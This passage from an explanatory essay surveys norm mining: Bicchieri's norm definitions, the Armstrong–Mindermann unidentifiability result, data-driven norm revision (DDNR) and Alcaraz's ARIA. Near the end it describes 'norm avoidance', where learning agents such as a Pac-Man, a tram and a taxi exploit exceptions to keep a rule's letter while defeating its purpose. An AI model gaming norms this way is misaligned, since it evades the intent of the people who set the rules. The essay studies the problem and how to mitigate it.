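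A rival definition by Brennan and colleagues (2013), which the encyclopedia entry also describes, requires that a significant proportion of the group personally support the principle, and that a significant proportion know this. The two definitions can classify the same case differently when people misjudge each other. In a 1972 study by Dawes, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only 50% of other landlords would be. Dawes asked about willingness, not approval, but people could misjudge approval in the same way. If each landlord privately approved of such tenants but thought the others disapproved, a rule against renting to them could meet Bicchieri's conditions even though no landlord supported it. It would not count as a norm under Brennan and colleagues' definition.

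A stakeholder model of what a group "considers right" therefore has to specify whether this means the members' own views or their beliefs about one another's views. Behaviour is better evidence of the latter. Bicchieri reports that people's personal beliefs about honesty tend to be uncorrelated with their behaviour, while their beliefs about what their group approves of are regularly correlated with it. Someone may follow a rule she privately rejects because she thinks everyone else believes in it.

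### When conduct and approval come apart

In the littering experiment described earlier, conduct changed while disapproval stayed the same. An experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), which the encyclopedia entry describes, measured what participants thought others approved of. They played a version of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide some money and a responder accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The proposer had three options:

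- $5 each.
- $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder.
- "Coin", which picked one of these two divisions at random.

Most participants believed that a majority considered both the equal split and Coin fair. They then played under three conditions, which differed only in what the responder knew:

| What the responder knew | What proposers did |
|---|---|
| That Coin was available, and whether the proposer had chosen it | Chose Coin more often than in the other two conditions |
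| Nothing about Coin | Chose $5 each much more often than Coin |
| That Coin was available, but not whether the proposer had chosen it | Chose $8 and $2 more often than anything else |

In the last condition, a proposer could take $8 and let the responder think the coin had decided. A program that mined only those games would propose a norm of keeping $8, the one option missing from the participants' list of fair choices. With records from all three conditions, it could detect that proposers changed their behaviour when others could identify their choice. The taxi company could similarly compare places where other drivers are watching with places where nobody is. If drivers stop only when they are alone, they probably expect someone to object, although the log won't show whether they fear a colleague's disapproval or a police fine.

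### One record, several causes

A hypothetical driver who always drives past waiting passengers might do so for any of the five reasons in this table. The log would be the same in every case, but what the driver would do if circumstances changed depends on the reason.

| Why she drives on (invented) | If stopping carried no risk of a crash or fine | If most other drivers began to stop | If she saw another driver stop |
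|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Drives on | Drives on | Doesn't mind |
| Fear of a crash or fine | Stops | Drives on | Doesn't mind |
| Her taxi is too long for the available gaps | Drives on | Drives on | Doesn't mind |
| Social norm | Drives on | May begin to stop | Disapproves |
| Moral conviction | Drives on | Drives on | Disapproves |

The company's logs cover only moments when the driver would have gained by stopping, which should rule out some of these explanations. But what counts as a gain is a human judgment, as is the baseline for the odds calculation.

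Even a real norm can persist for several reasons at once. Bicchieri describes a society in which almost everyone returns favours, but people follow strategies that differ in how severely they punish those who don't. She calls the resulting behaviours "observationally equivalent". Each person reciprocates because it is in their own long-term interest, whether or not they think it right. People can also conform to a norm without caring about it, like foreign women who cover their heads in a Muslim country to avoid sanctions. Dastani and colleagues note that social psychologists use "compliance" to mean acting in line with social pressure while disagreeing in private. In norm mining, the word usually just means obeying a norm.

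The table's answers are all the same for habit and for lack of room, so an observer also has to check whether the driver could have stopped. In NormGym, the simulated café described earlier, Li and colleagues kept every forbidden move physically possible, so an agent that never made one could have done so. With logs of real behaviour, an observer can seldom be sure that the alternative was possible.

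Sanctions help with the last column. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, norms typically appear as common patterns of behaviour that social sanctions maintain. But an observer who looks only for punishment can miss disapproval. In a further experiment by Chavez and Bicchieri (2013), bystanders could add to or deduct from the earnings of people who had played an ultimatum game. They tended to compensate victims of unfair offers and punished the offenders only when they couldn't compensate anyone. Punishing also tends to leave the punisher worse off, so each witness has a reason to leave it to somebody else. Sometimes an observer can't tell the sanction from the offence. A taxi driver who blocks another may be breaking a norm or punishing the other driver for breaking one.

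Another sign of a norm, which some of the Bayesian methods use, is that people follow it even when doing so disadvantages them. According to Bicchieri, conventions such as using a common language serve each person's own interests, whereas social norms arise where individual and group interests conflict. The trouble people take to evade a norm can also reveal it. In a 1972 study, Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of their catch. A log of meals would have shown little sharing, but the hunters would have had no reason to avoid company if nobody expected them to share. However, people may drop a norm when following it disadvantages them too much. In repeated experiments on cooperation, players start by cooperating but soon stop when they notice what they are losing. Compliance despite a disadvantage is therefore stronger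 evidence for a norm than the lack of such compliance is against one.

### What a perfect record would leave open

These comparisons assume that drivers respond sensibly to risks, fines and other people's opinions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what an observer can infer without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. Together they produce her policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

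p(R) = π

Suppose the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her for longer would add nothing. The observer still can't work out the reward, because for any policy and any reward, some planner connects them. One such planner produces π whatever the reward is. Three extreme explanations of the invented driver who always drives past passengers are:

- She wants nothing, and would drive past whatever she wanted.
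- Driving past is exactly what she wants, and she chooses it rationally.
- Driving past is exactly what she doesn't want, and she always chooses what she wants least.

For every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, there is another that reverses both the reward and the planner and fits the behaviour equally well. Someone who wants to earn money and is good at it behaves the same way as someone who wants to lose money and is equally bad at that.

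Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as a scientist usually would, does not rule out such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show why, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Any explanation of the driver's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce her policy. The three extreme explanations contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible, and a mirror image is hardly longer than the original. A realistic explanation must also record how strongly each bias affects each decision, which probably makes it longer.

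Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is an argument and not a proof. The result also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, because one could always invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. But an observer can't rely on a general preference for simplicity to find a person's real motives. The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

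They illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be inferring from his confidence that he has the winning hand. She would call in either case. One could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that also requires assumptions about how people behave.

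The theorem concerns rewards, so its relevance to norms needs an argument. Suppose that the policy depends on a set of norms N as well:

p(R, N) = π

In principle, the result about rewards applies fully to norms too. The planner that always produces π does so whatever the norms are, so every set of norms fits every record. The driver might even be obliged to stop and never do so. Observing sanctions doesn't remove the problem in principle, because frowning is also behaviour, and a person could frown at what she approves of.

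In practice, norm mining methods restrict the planner. Cranefield and colleagues assumed a rate of compliance, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan assumed that agents are more likely to choose better actions. These are normative assumptions, and the theorem implies that the data alone can't justify them.

The theorem is no reason to believe the absurd explanations, and some assumptions are much safer than others. "People usually frown at what they disapprove of" is more plausible than "drivers weigh every risk correctly", so adding data about reactions still helps. But even common-sense assumptions can vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If the taxi only has to copy drivers in familiar situations, their policy is enough. It needs their reasons when it meets a situation that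 the logs don't cover, or when it should avoid the drivers' mistakes.

### Biased records

The invented company's logs cover only its own drivers. They leave out a cyclist who has to swerve around a stopped taxi and a passenger who gave up waiting. Both may have strong views about stopping, but no analysis of the logs can recover those views. The company would have to collect data from these people, or at least name the groups it has left out.

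When almost everyone breaks a rule, the record of their behaviour can also hide what people approve of. According to the encyclopedia entry, Reuben and Riedl (2013) studied groups whose members could each contribute to a common fund. When members couldn't punish each other, every group drifted towards contributing nothing. When they could, a significant subset of groups followed the rule that everyone should give as much as possible, and others followed various rules about fair shares. Outsiders had clear but conflicting views about what members ought to contribute. Someone who saw only the record from the groups without punishment would learn nothing about these rules or views. They would more readily infer that contributing was prohibited than that it was required, since hardly anyone contributed.

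On Bicchieri's account, though, widespread violations can also end a norm. If thieves overran an honest community, its members would stop expecting honesty and lose their reason to be honest. A log of thefts would look the same whether the members still disapproved of stealing or had stopped caring, so someone would have to ask them.

One way to ask comes from Krupka and Weber (2013). They described several actions to participants and had them rate how socially appropriate each one was. Participants earned money if their rating matched the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what they thought the group believed. The ratings then predicted how other people behaved in a game about dividing money. For the taxi company, a short questionnaire could include:

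1. How many drivers do you think stop for waiting passengers?
2. Do you think it is wrong to stop?
3. How many other drivers do you think would say it is wrong?
4. Would you keep driving past if most others stopped?

Krupka and Weber's payments suit the third question but not the second, which is about a person's own view, and nobody can check that against other people's answers.

Answers can also differ from conduct. In 1934 LaPiere reported that anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread in the United States, but the behaviour he witnessed was tolerant. Neither record is complete, since people may express a prejudice they wouldn't act on, or act politely because they are face to face. Hypothetical dilemmas such as those in the Moral Machine have the same limitation, since a participant who sacrifices a car's passengers on a screen may never buy a car that would do so. But self-interest influences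 hypothetical answers less, which is an advantage when they are used as evidence of what people approve of. People may also misreport their reasons. Some who give blood or return a lost wallet claim selfish motives, apparently because they think others expect self-interest. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

None of these remedies screens out unjust norms, because the evidence that such a norm exists can be strong. Bicchieri discusses honour killing, in which family members murder a relative, usually a woman, to restore the family's reputation. The killers repeatedly testify that their relatives, clan or village expected and encouraged the murder. Families that refuse face ridicule and ostracism, and those that comply kill a daughter or sister, so the norm passes the tests of expectations, sanctions and compliance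 despite great personal loss.

In Bicchieri's analysis, everyone would be best off if the whole community abandoned the practice, but a family would be worst off abandoning it alone. Many might therefore comply with a norm they want to end, and a confidential survey could reveal this. If they sincerely endorsed the norm, the survey would confirm the mined norm, and a stakeholder model that included it would be accurate. The case against obeying it would then have to come from a moral principle. For example, Kim and colleagues' principle of respect for autonomy rules out murder, however many people approve of it, because murder interferes with the victim's own plans.

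## Should mined norms replace expert-written ones or correct them?

Mined norms can misrepresent what people approve of, and experts can overlook exceptions that everyone in the trade knows. A compromise is to combine records of behaviour with human judgement. A person labels each trace (the record of one run) as good or bad, and a program looks for a norm that the bad traces violate and the good ones don't. If a norm is already in force, the program can look for a small change that corrects it.

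*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) points out that designers often know what a system should achieve but not which rule would achieve it. The operator of a road network may want to prevent collisions but can't simply forbid them, because drivers don't entirely control whether they collide. If every recorded collision happened at a very high speed, the operator can forbid those speeds instead.

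### Norms with deadlines

These norms have three parts: a condition that triggers the norm, a state that it forbids or requires, and a deadline at which it lapses. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell’Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that enters the second kilometre of a motorway and must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. A trace violates a prohibition if the forbidden state occurs after the condition and before the deadline. It violates an obligation if the deadline arrives before the required state has occurred.

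Suppose a judge labels four journeys by the invented taxi company's drivers, and the company compares two norms:

| Journey (invented data) | Label | "Never stop" | "No stopping between entering the high street and leaving it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the high street, stops, leaves it | Bad | Violation | Violation |
| Enters the high street, leaves it, stops | Good | Violation | No violation |
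| Stops, enters the high street, leaves it | Good | Violation | No violation |
| Enters the high street, leaves it | Good | No violation | No violation |

"Never stop" agrees with the label on only two journeys. Adding a condition (entering the high street) and a deadline (leaving it) corrects the other two. Counting stops would not have revealed this correction, because the judge's objection depended on the order of events. The drivers stopped in three of the journeys, and the judge objected to only one.

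Some labels don't fit any norm of this form. Suppose the log records one state per minute, and the judge accepts a one-minute stop but not a two-minute stop. The two traces contain the same states in the same order, except that one repeats a state. Dell'Anna and colleagues note that a conditional norm can't distinguish such traces. The company would have to add a fact such as "has been stopped for over a minute" to its records, and somebody would first have to suspect that the length of the stop mattered.

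### Why an exact search may be impractical

Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that finding a norm that fits every label is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed norm by reading through the traces, but no known method quickly finds a fitting norm for every set of traces, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The condition, the forbidden states and the deadline can each be any subset of the states, so ten states give 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and 20 states give about a billion billion. A clever search can skip most of them in many cases, but not reliably in all.

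The proof shows that a quick method for finding norms would also quickly solve 3SAT, a logic puzzle known to be hard. Solving 3SAT means setting each variable to true or false so that every requirement in a list is met. Each requirement gives three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and at least one must hold.

The translation from a puzzle to labelled traces uses a state s that must trigger the norm and a state t that the norm must forbid. Each variable has one state for "true" and another for "false", and the labels force exactly one of the two to be a deadline. Each requirement becomes a good trace that starts at s, passes through the states for its three alternatives, and ends at t. This trace complies only if at least one of the three states is a deadline. A norm that fits all the labels therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

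Finding the smallest revision of an existing norm is also NP-complete. A revision's size could be measured as the number of alternatives it adds to or removes from the norm's three parts. Small revisions are useful because people may already have accepted the existing norm.

A company with large logs therefore can't count on finding a perfect norm or the smallest correction. Real labels contain mistakes and contradictions that no norm could fit, so an approximate norm may be good enough if the company can measure how far it is from the labels.

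### Revising norms on a simulated motorway

The 2022 paper introduces such an approximate method, DDNR (Data-Driven Norm Revision). It starts with an existing prohibition and a set of labelled traces, then generates variants by broadening or narrowing the prohibition's condition, forbidden state or deadline, using only facts that occur in the traces. It keeps the variant with the highest accuracy, the share of traces where the norm agrees with the label.

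Weakening a norm makes it forbid less, strengthening it makes it forbid more, and an alteration can do both. In the experiments, the program tried only the eight nearest values of each kind of fact. A limit of 10 km/h might therefore rise to 24 km/h but not to 40, even if 40 would fit the labels best. Revising the same norm several times didn't improve the results.

Dell’Anna and colleagues tested DDNR in a traffic simulator, on ten kilometres of motorway with cars and lorries. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norm and the rest ignored it. A journey was good if the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second and it took less than 450 seconds. DDNR received the labels but not the rule behind them. In each of 100 runs, 1,500 vehicles drove under a randomly chosen speed norm. The average accuracies were:

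| Revision and test journeys | Original norm | Revised norm |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening, same journeys | 54% | 56% |
| Strengthening, same journeys | 54% | 75% |
| Alteration, same journeys | 54% | 78% |
| Alteration, journeys held back from the same runs | 53% | 78% |
| Alteration, new journeys with no norm in force | 50% | 59% |

(The paper's conclusion gives average improvements of about 30% and 13%, which don't match its own tables.)

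Weakening hardly helped because most of the random norms were already too lenient. Choosing the variant by its accuracy was essential, since a random choice among the altered norms scored only 51%. But the original norms were easy to beat. On average, 52.5% of the journeys were good, so a norm that forbade nothing would have done about as well as the original ones. An expert would probably have started with better norms, leaving less room for improvement.

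The result for new journeys matters most in practice because enforcing a revised norm would change how people drive. DDNR fitted its revisions to driving under the old norm, and most of the improvement disappeared when people drove differently. The experiments measured how well the norms agreed with the labels, but not whether enforcing the revised norms would reduce emissions or delays.

Dell'Anna and colleagues also describe how the data can lead DDNR to revise a norm in the wrong direction. If a very low speed limit causes a traffic jam, all the journeys are slow and get bad labels, but none of them violates the norm. From this evidence, DDNR can only make the limit stricter, although the designer may need to relax it. The researchers recommend collecting data under different norms, or under none. This is easy in a simulator, but in a city it would mean suspending a traffic rule to find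 out whether it was needed.

The designer also has to decide which mistakes matter most. In one of the paper's illustrations, with six good and six bad journeys, one norm allows five of the good journeys and forbids four of the bad ones, so its accuracy is 75%. Another forbids all six bad journeys but allows only two good ones, so its accuracy is 67%. If a bad journey means a crash, the less accurate norm may be the better choice. DDNR can use measures other than accuracy, but the designer can't tell from the traces which measure is right.

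Revising several norms separately can also make them inconsistent with each other. In another illustration, one revised norm allows all four journeys and the other forbids all four. Each norm is correct for two of the journeys, but a driver who has to obey both can't make any of them. DDNR can avoid this by evaluating combinations of norms, though with many norms it can only try a random sample of the combinations.

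### Who supplies the labels

DDNR treats the labels as correct and doesn't specify whether a person or a program should supply them. In the simulation, the rule about emissions and travel time labelled 150,000 journeys without any human work. Automatic labelling works only if a sensor can measure what makes a journey good. If a person spent 30 seconds judging each journey, a set of 1,500 would take twelve and a half hours. The paper doesn't measure how much work human labelling takes, though it takes less skill than writing norms.

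Who labels the data also determines whose norm the program finds. Labels based on emissions produce a norm that serves the road operator's goals, whether or not drivers think breaking it is wrong. To model what cyclists consider right, the company would need labels from cyclists.

Alcaraz mentions another limitation of human behavioural data, citing a study which found that people don't hold humans and artificial agents to the same moral standards. Passengers might forgive a human driver for stopping on the road but expect a driverless taxi to find a parking spot. Logs of human driving can't show this difference, but labellers can judge the taxi's own behaviour.

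Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by having the program select which cases people label. *Do agents dream of abiding by the rules?* (2023) presents a framework that combines active learning with simulation to formalise norms about non-compliant behaviour. The simulation explores what agents might do, and people provide input on the cases the program selects. The paper is motivated by legal rules that are hard to express formally, such as those on the unclear boundary between tax planning and tax avoidance.

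Suppose, for example, that a regulator accepts short stops on the road and objects to long ones, and the limit lies somewhere between 0 and 256 seconds. The program simulates a stop of 128 seconds for the regulator to judge. If the regulator accepts it, the next simulated stop lasts 192 seconds, and if not, 64. Eight answers are enough to find the limit to within a second. With ordinary journeys, the regulator might have to label hundreds before two stops happened to fall just on either side of the limit.

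That calculation assumes that only the length of the stop matters and that the regulator answers consistently. If the answer also depends on the traffic, the width of the road and the time of day, the regulator has to answer many more questions. People also hesitate and disagree over borderline cases, so labelling them may take longer and be less reliable than labelling obvious ones.

Simulation also helps with prohibitions that nobody breaks, which are hard to find in logs. The program can produce the missing violation for a person to judge, without endangering anyone. But it can produce only situations that the simulator represents, so a simulator without cyclists will never show anyone a stop that forces a cyclist into fast traffic.

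### How the approaches compare

None of these experiments compares mined or revised norms with norms that an expert wrote for the same community. DDNR started with random norms, and Alcaraz compared ARIA, his algorithm for learning exceptions, with a standard classifier. The claim that mining saves labour has therefore been argued but not measured. A test could have experts and a mining program study the same community, then compare their errors and the hours of work each required, including time spent collecting, labelling and checking the data.

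The table summarises how the approaches differ.

| | Written by experts | Mined from behaviour | Revised with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Writing norms, exceptions and attacks | Collecting data, choosing attributes, checking results | Writing a first norm, collecting and labelling traces |
| Exceptions | Those the experts think of | Those people act on, if the data record the reason | Those that occur in the labelled traces |
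| Accuracy | Seldom measured | Mostly measured in simulations, often with many false norms | Good on familiar journeys and much worse on new ones, in one simulation |
| Transparency | The authors can explain their reasons | People can read the rules, but the reasons are missing | People can check which labelled cases led to a change |
| Authority | Depends on the author's right to set the norm | None until somebody adopts the norm | Depends on who labels the traces and adopts the change |
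| Privacy | May reveal business secrets | Usually requires records of individuals | Requires such records unless the traces are simulated |
| Upkeep | Edit the norm when the rule changes | Collect new records and mine again | Label again, with new traces if behaviour has changed |

The privacy problem arises partly because the company needs drivers' names to tell one driver's habit from a shared rule. The finished graph may also reveal something about an individual. ARIA can add an attack that corrects only one error, so an exception for stopping outside a dialysis clinic could come from a single driver's visit. The company could require evidence from several drivers for every exception, which would also remove some coincidences, but it would lose rare exceptions that are genuine.

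If designers mine the norms only once, as Alcaraz intends, they will miss later changes. Mining them again helps only after enough new behaviour has accumulated. Suppose the invented city lifts its ban. An expert could delete the ban that day. But if drivers then stopped in half of the next 250 moments, they would still have kept going in 85% of all 1,250 logged moments. The company could use only the 250 new moments, but these would include about 12 emergencies instead of 50, which is little evidence for an exception.

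DDNR's developers designed it for changing goals. If the motorway operator lowered its emissions target, a program could relabel the old journeys in seconds and revise the norm straight away. A change in how people drive would still require new journeys, and relabelling that depends on human judgement would take more of the labellers' time.

### Exceptions that an agent brings about

An exception can also give an agent a way around a norm, as when the taxi in the simulated town waited until evening so that it could speed. Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for formally following a norm while circumventing its purpose. As a human example, he cites reports that more people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly to get around restrictions on going outside.

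In his main example, from Neufeld and colleagues, a "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. But eating ghosts also earns a reward, so a learning agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts and eat them. Doing so violates no norm, although the exception was meant as a last resort.

Alcaraz defines norm avoidance for a single step from one state to the next. The step must fail to comply with a norm that an exception has defeated, and the definition then gives two conditions that can excuse the agent:

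- Something other than the agent brought about the exception, and no route to the agent's goal complied with the norm.
- The exception arose on a fully compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and no compliant route would have left the norm in force.

As he words the definition, the step counts as avoidance unless both conditions hold. A car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road would then count as avoidance, though he treats this as correct behaviour. The definition makes more sense if either condition is enough to rule out avoidance. Pac-Man approaching an orange ghost just to eat it would still count as avoidance.

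To reduce norm avoidance, Alcaraz has the agent learn how much each action contributes to defeating a norm. The agent is responsible for the defeat if another available action would have made it less likely. The simplest version of his method ranks actions by three criteria in turn:

1. The fewest violations.
2. The least non-compliance with norms that the agent itself has defeated.
3. The highest reward.

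A second version also uses a list of goals from the designer and prefers the most compliant route to them. A third also accepts an exception that the agent brings about while legitimately pursuing another goal. Alcaraz tried the methods on six small cases. In one, a tram may break the speed limit only if it is late, so a tram that just maximises reward waits for more passengers and then speeds. Maximising reward led to the right behaviour in one case, and the three versions of his method were right in four, five and six. But he wrote all the norms in these cases by hand, and the cases involved no chance events. He acknowledges that no existing method guarantees that agents won't avoid norms. His own doesn't cover agents that cooperate to defeat each other's norms.

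Alcaraz didn't test whether mined exceptions make norm avoidance more likely, but there is reason to expect it. ARIA selects facts that predict what people do, and some of those facts may result from the action. Suppose the invented drivers nearly always switch on their hazard lights when they stop. "Hazard lights on" would then predict stops well, and ARIA could make it an exception to the ban. The taxi could then stop anywhere by switching on its hazard lights. An expert would be unlikely to write such an exception.

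Alcaraz's method might prevent this trick, because the taxi would be responsible for the exception. It wouldn't help with false exceptions that the taxi didn't cause. For example, a mined model might treat a waiting passenger as a reason to stop.

On the other hand, the known cases of norm avoidance came from exceptions that people wrote by hand, and mining could have prevented some of them. If human drivers seldom speed when they are late, ARIA has no reason to learn that lateness permits speeding. Alcaraz also argues that agents that learn from demonstrations shouldn't avoid norms if the demonstrators don't. But this applies to agents that copy people, whereas an agent trained on mined norms looks for the most rewarding behaviour those norms allow and may find opportunities that no driver used. Alcaraz reviewed other systems that both extract norms and train agents to follow them, and found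 no explicit mention of this kind of gaming.

Behaviour also doesn't show whether an exception cancels a duty or only outweighs it. Philosophers use the term "prima facie obligation" for a duty that other considerations can outweigh. If an emergency only outweighs the duty not to block the road, a taxi still has a reason to avoid emergencies in which it would block the road. Alcaraz doubts that an agent can draw this distinction without more expert knowledge. An expert could check each mined exception by asking whether the agent could create the conditions for it, and whether the stakeholders would still accept the exception if the agent did. ARIA's graphs were small in the published tests, so this check needn't take long.

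### Dividing the work by stakeholder

Given these weaknesses, where good expert-written norms exist, mined norms are better suited to correcting them than to replacing them. One could write the models of the law and the manufacturer by hand, mine the users' norms and have experts review the result. This is close to Alcaraz's proposal, and it respects the authority of legislators and manufacturers to set their own norms. Alcaraz reports that Arnold and colleagues also favour a combination, in which predefined norms guide an agent that keeps learning from observed behaviour.

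Mining can also help check the norms that experts write. Suppose the invented company checks its original logs against a written ban on stopping, with an exception for emergency vehicles. Only the 15 unexplained stops conflict with the ban, so a reviewer would investigate 15 moments instead of 1,000. If nine of the drivers had stopped for children or obstacles and six to buy breakfast, the company could propose an exception for hazards and still treat the breakfast stops as violations. The police would have to approve the exception before it became part of their model.

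This check finds only cases where the drivers' behaviour differs from the written norm. If the expert and the drivers all ignore cyclists, the logs will contain no such difference to investigate.

The division of labour could also put users at a disadvantage in the debate between stakeholder models. A manufacturer can choose arguments to win the debate, including attacks on what users are likely to say. The mined user model contains only what past behaviour revealed, so it contains no replies to arguments that never came up. Alcaraz recognises that balancing opinions is harder when the system has inferred some of them from data. He suggests that language models could conduct the debate and introduce arguments that nobody thought of at design time, but then some of the arguments made for users might come from neither the users nor their behaviour.

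Expert review carries a similar risk, because an expert who deletes every mined norm that looks odd may remove the knowledge that the experts lacked. It would be safer for the expert to look for technical faults, such as coincidences, consequences mistaken for reasons, and exceptions that the agent could exploit. A sample of users could then judge some borderline cases to check whether the remaining norms represent users' views. If the designers reject an accurately mined norm as unjust, they should record that decision separately, so that nobody mistakes their moral judgement for the users' opinion.

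The proposal leaves out people who have neither a written model nor any behaviour in the logs, such as the cyclists in the invented city. But the company could ask them to judge a few dozen simulated stops, and so get some evidence of their norms without tracking their journeys.
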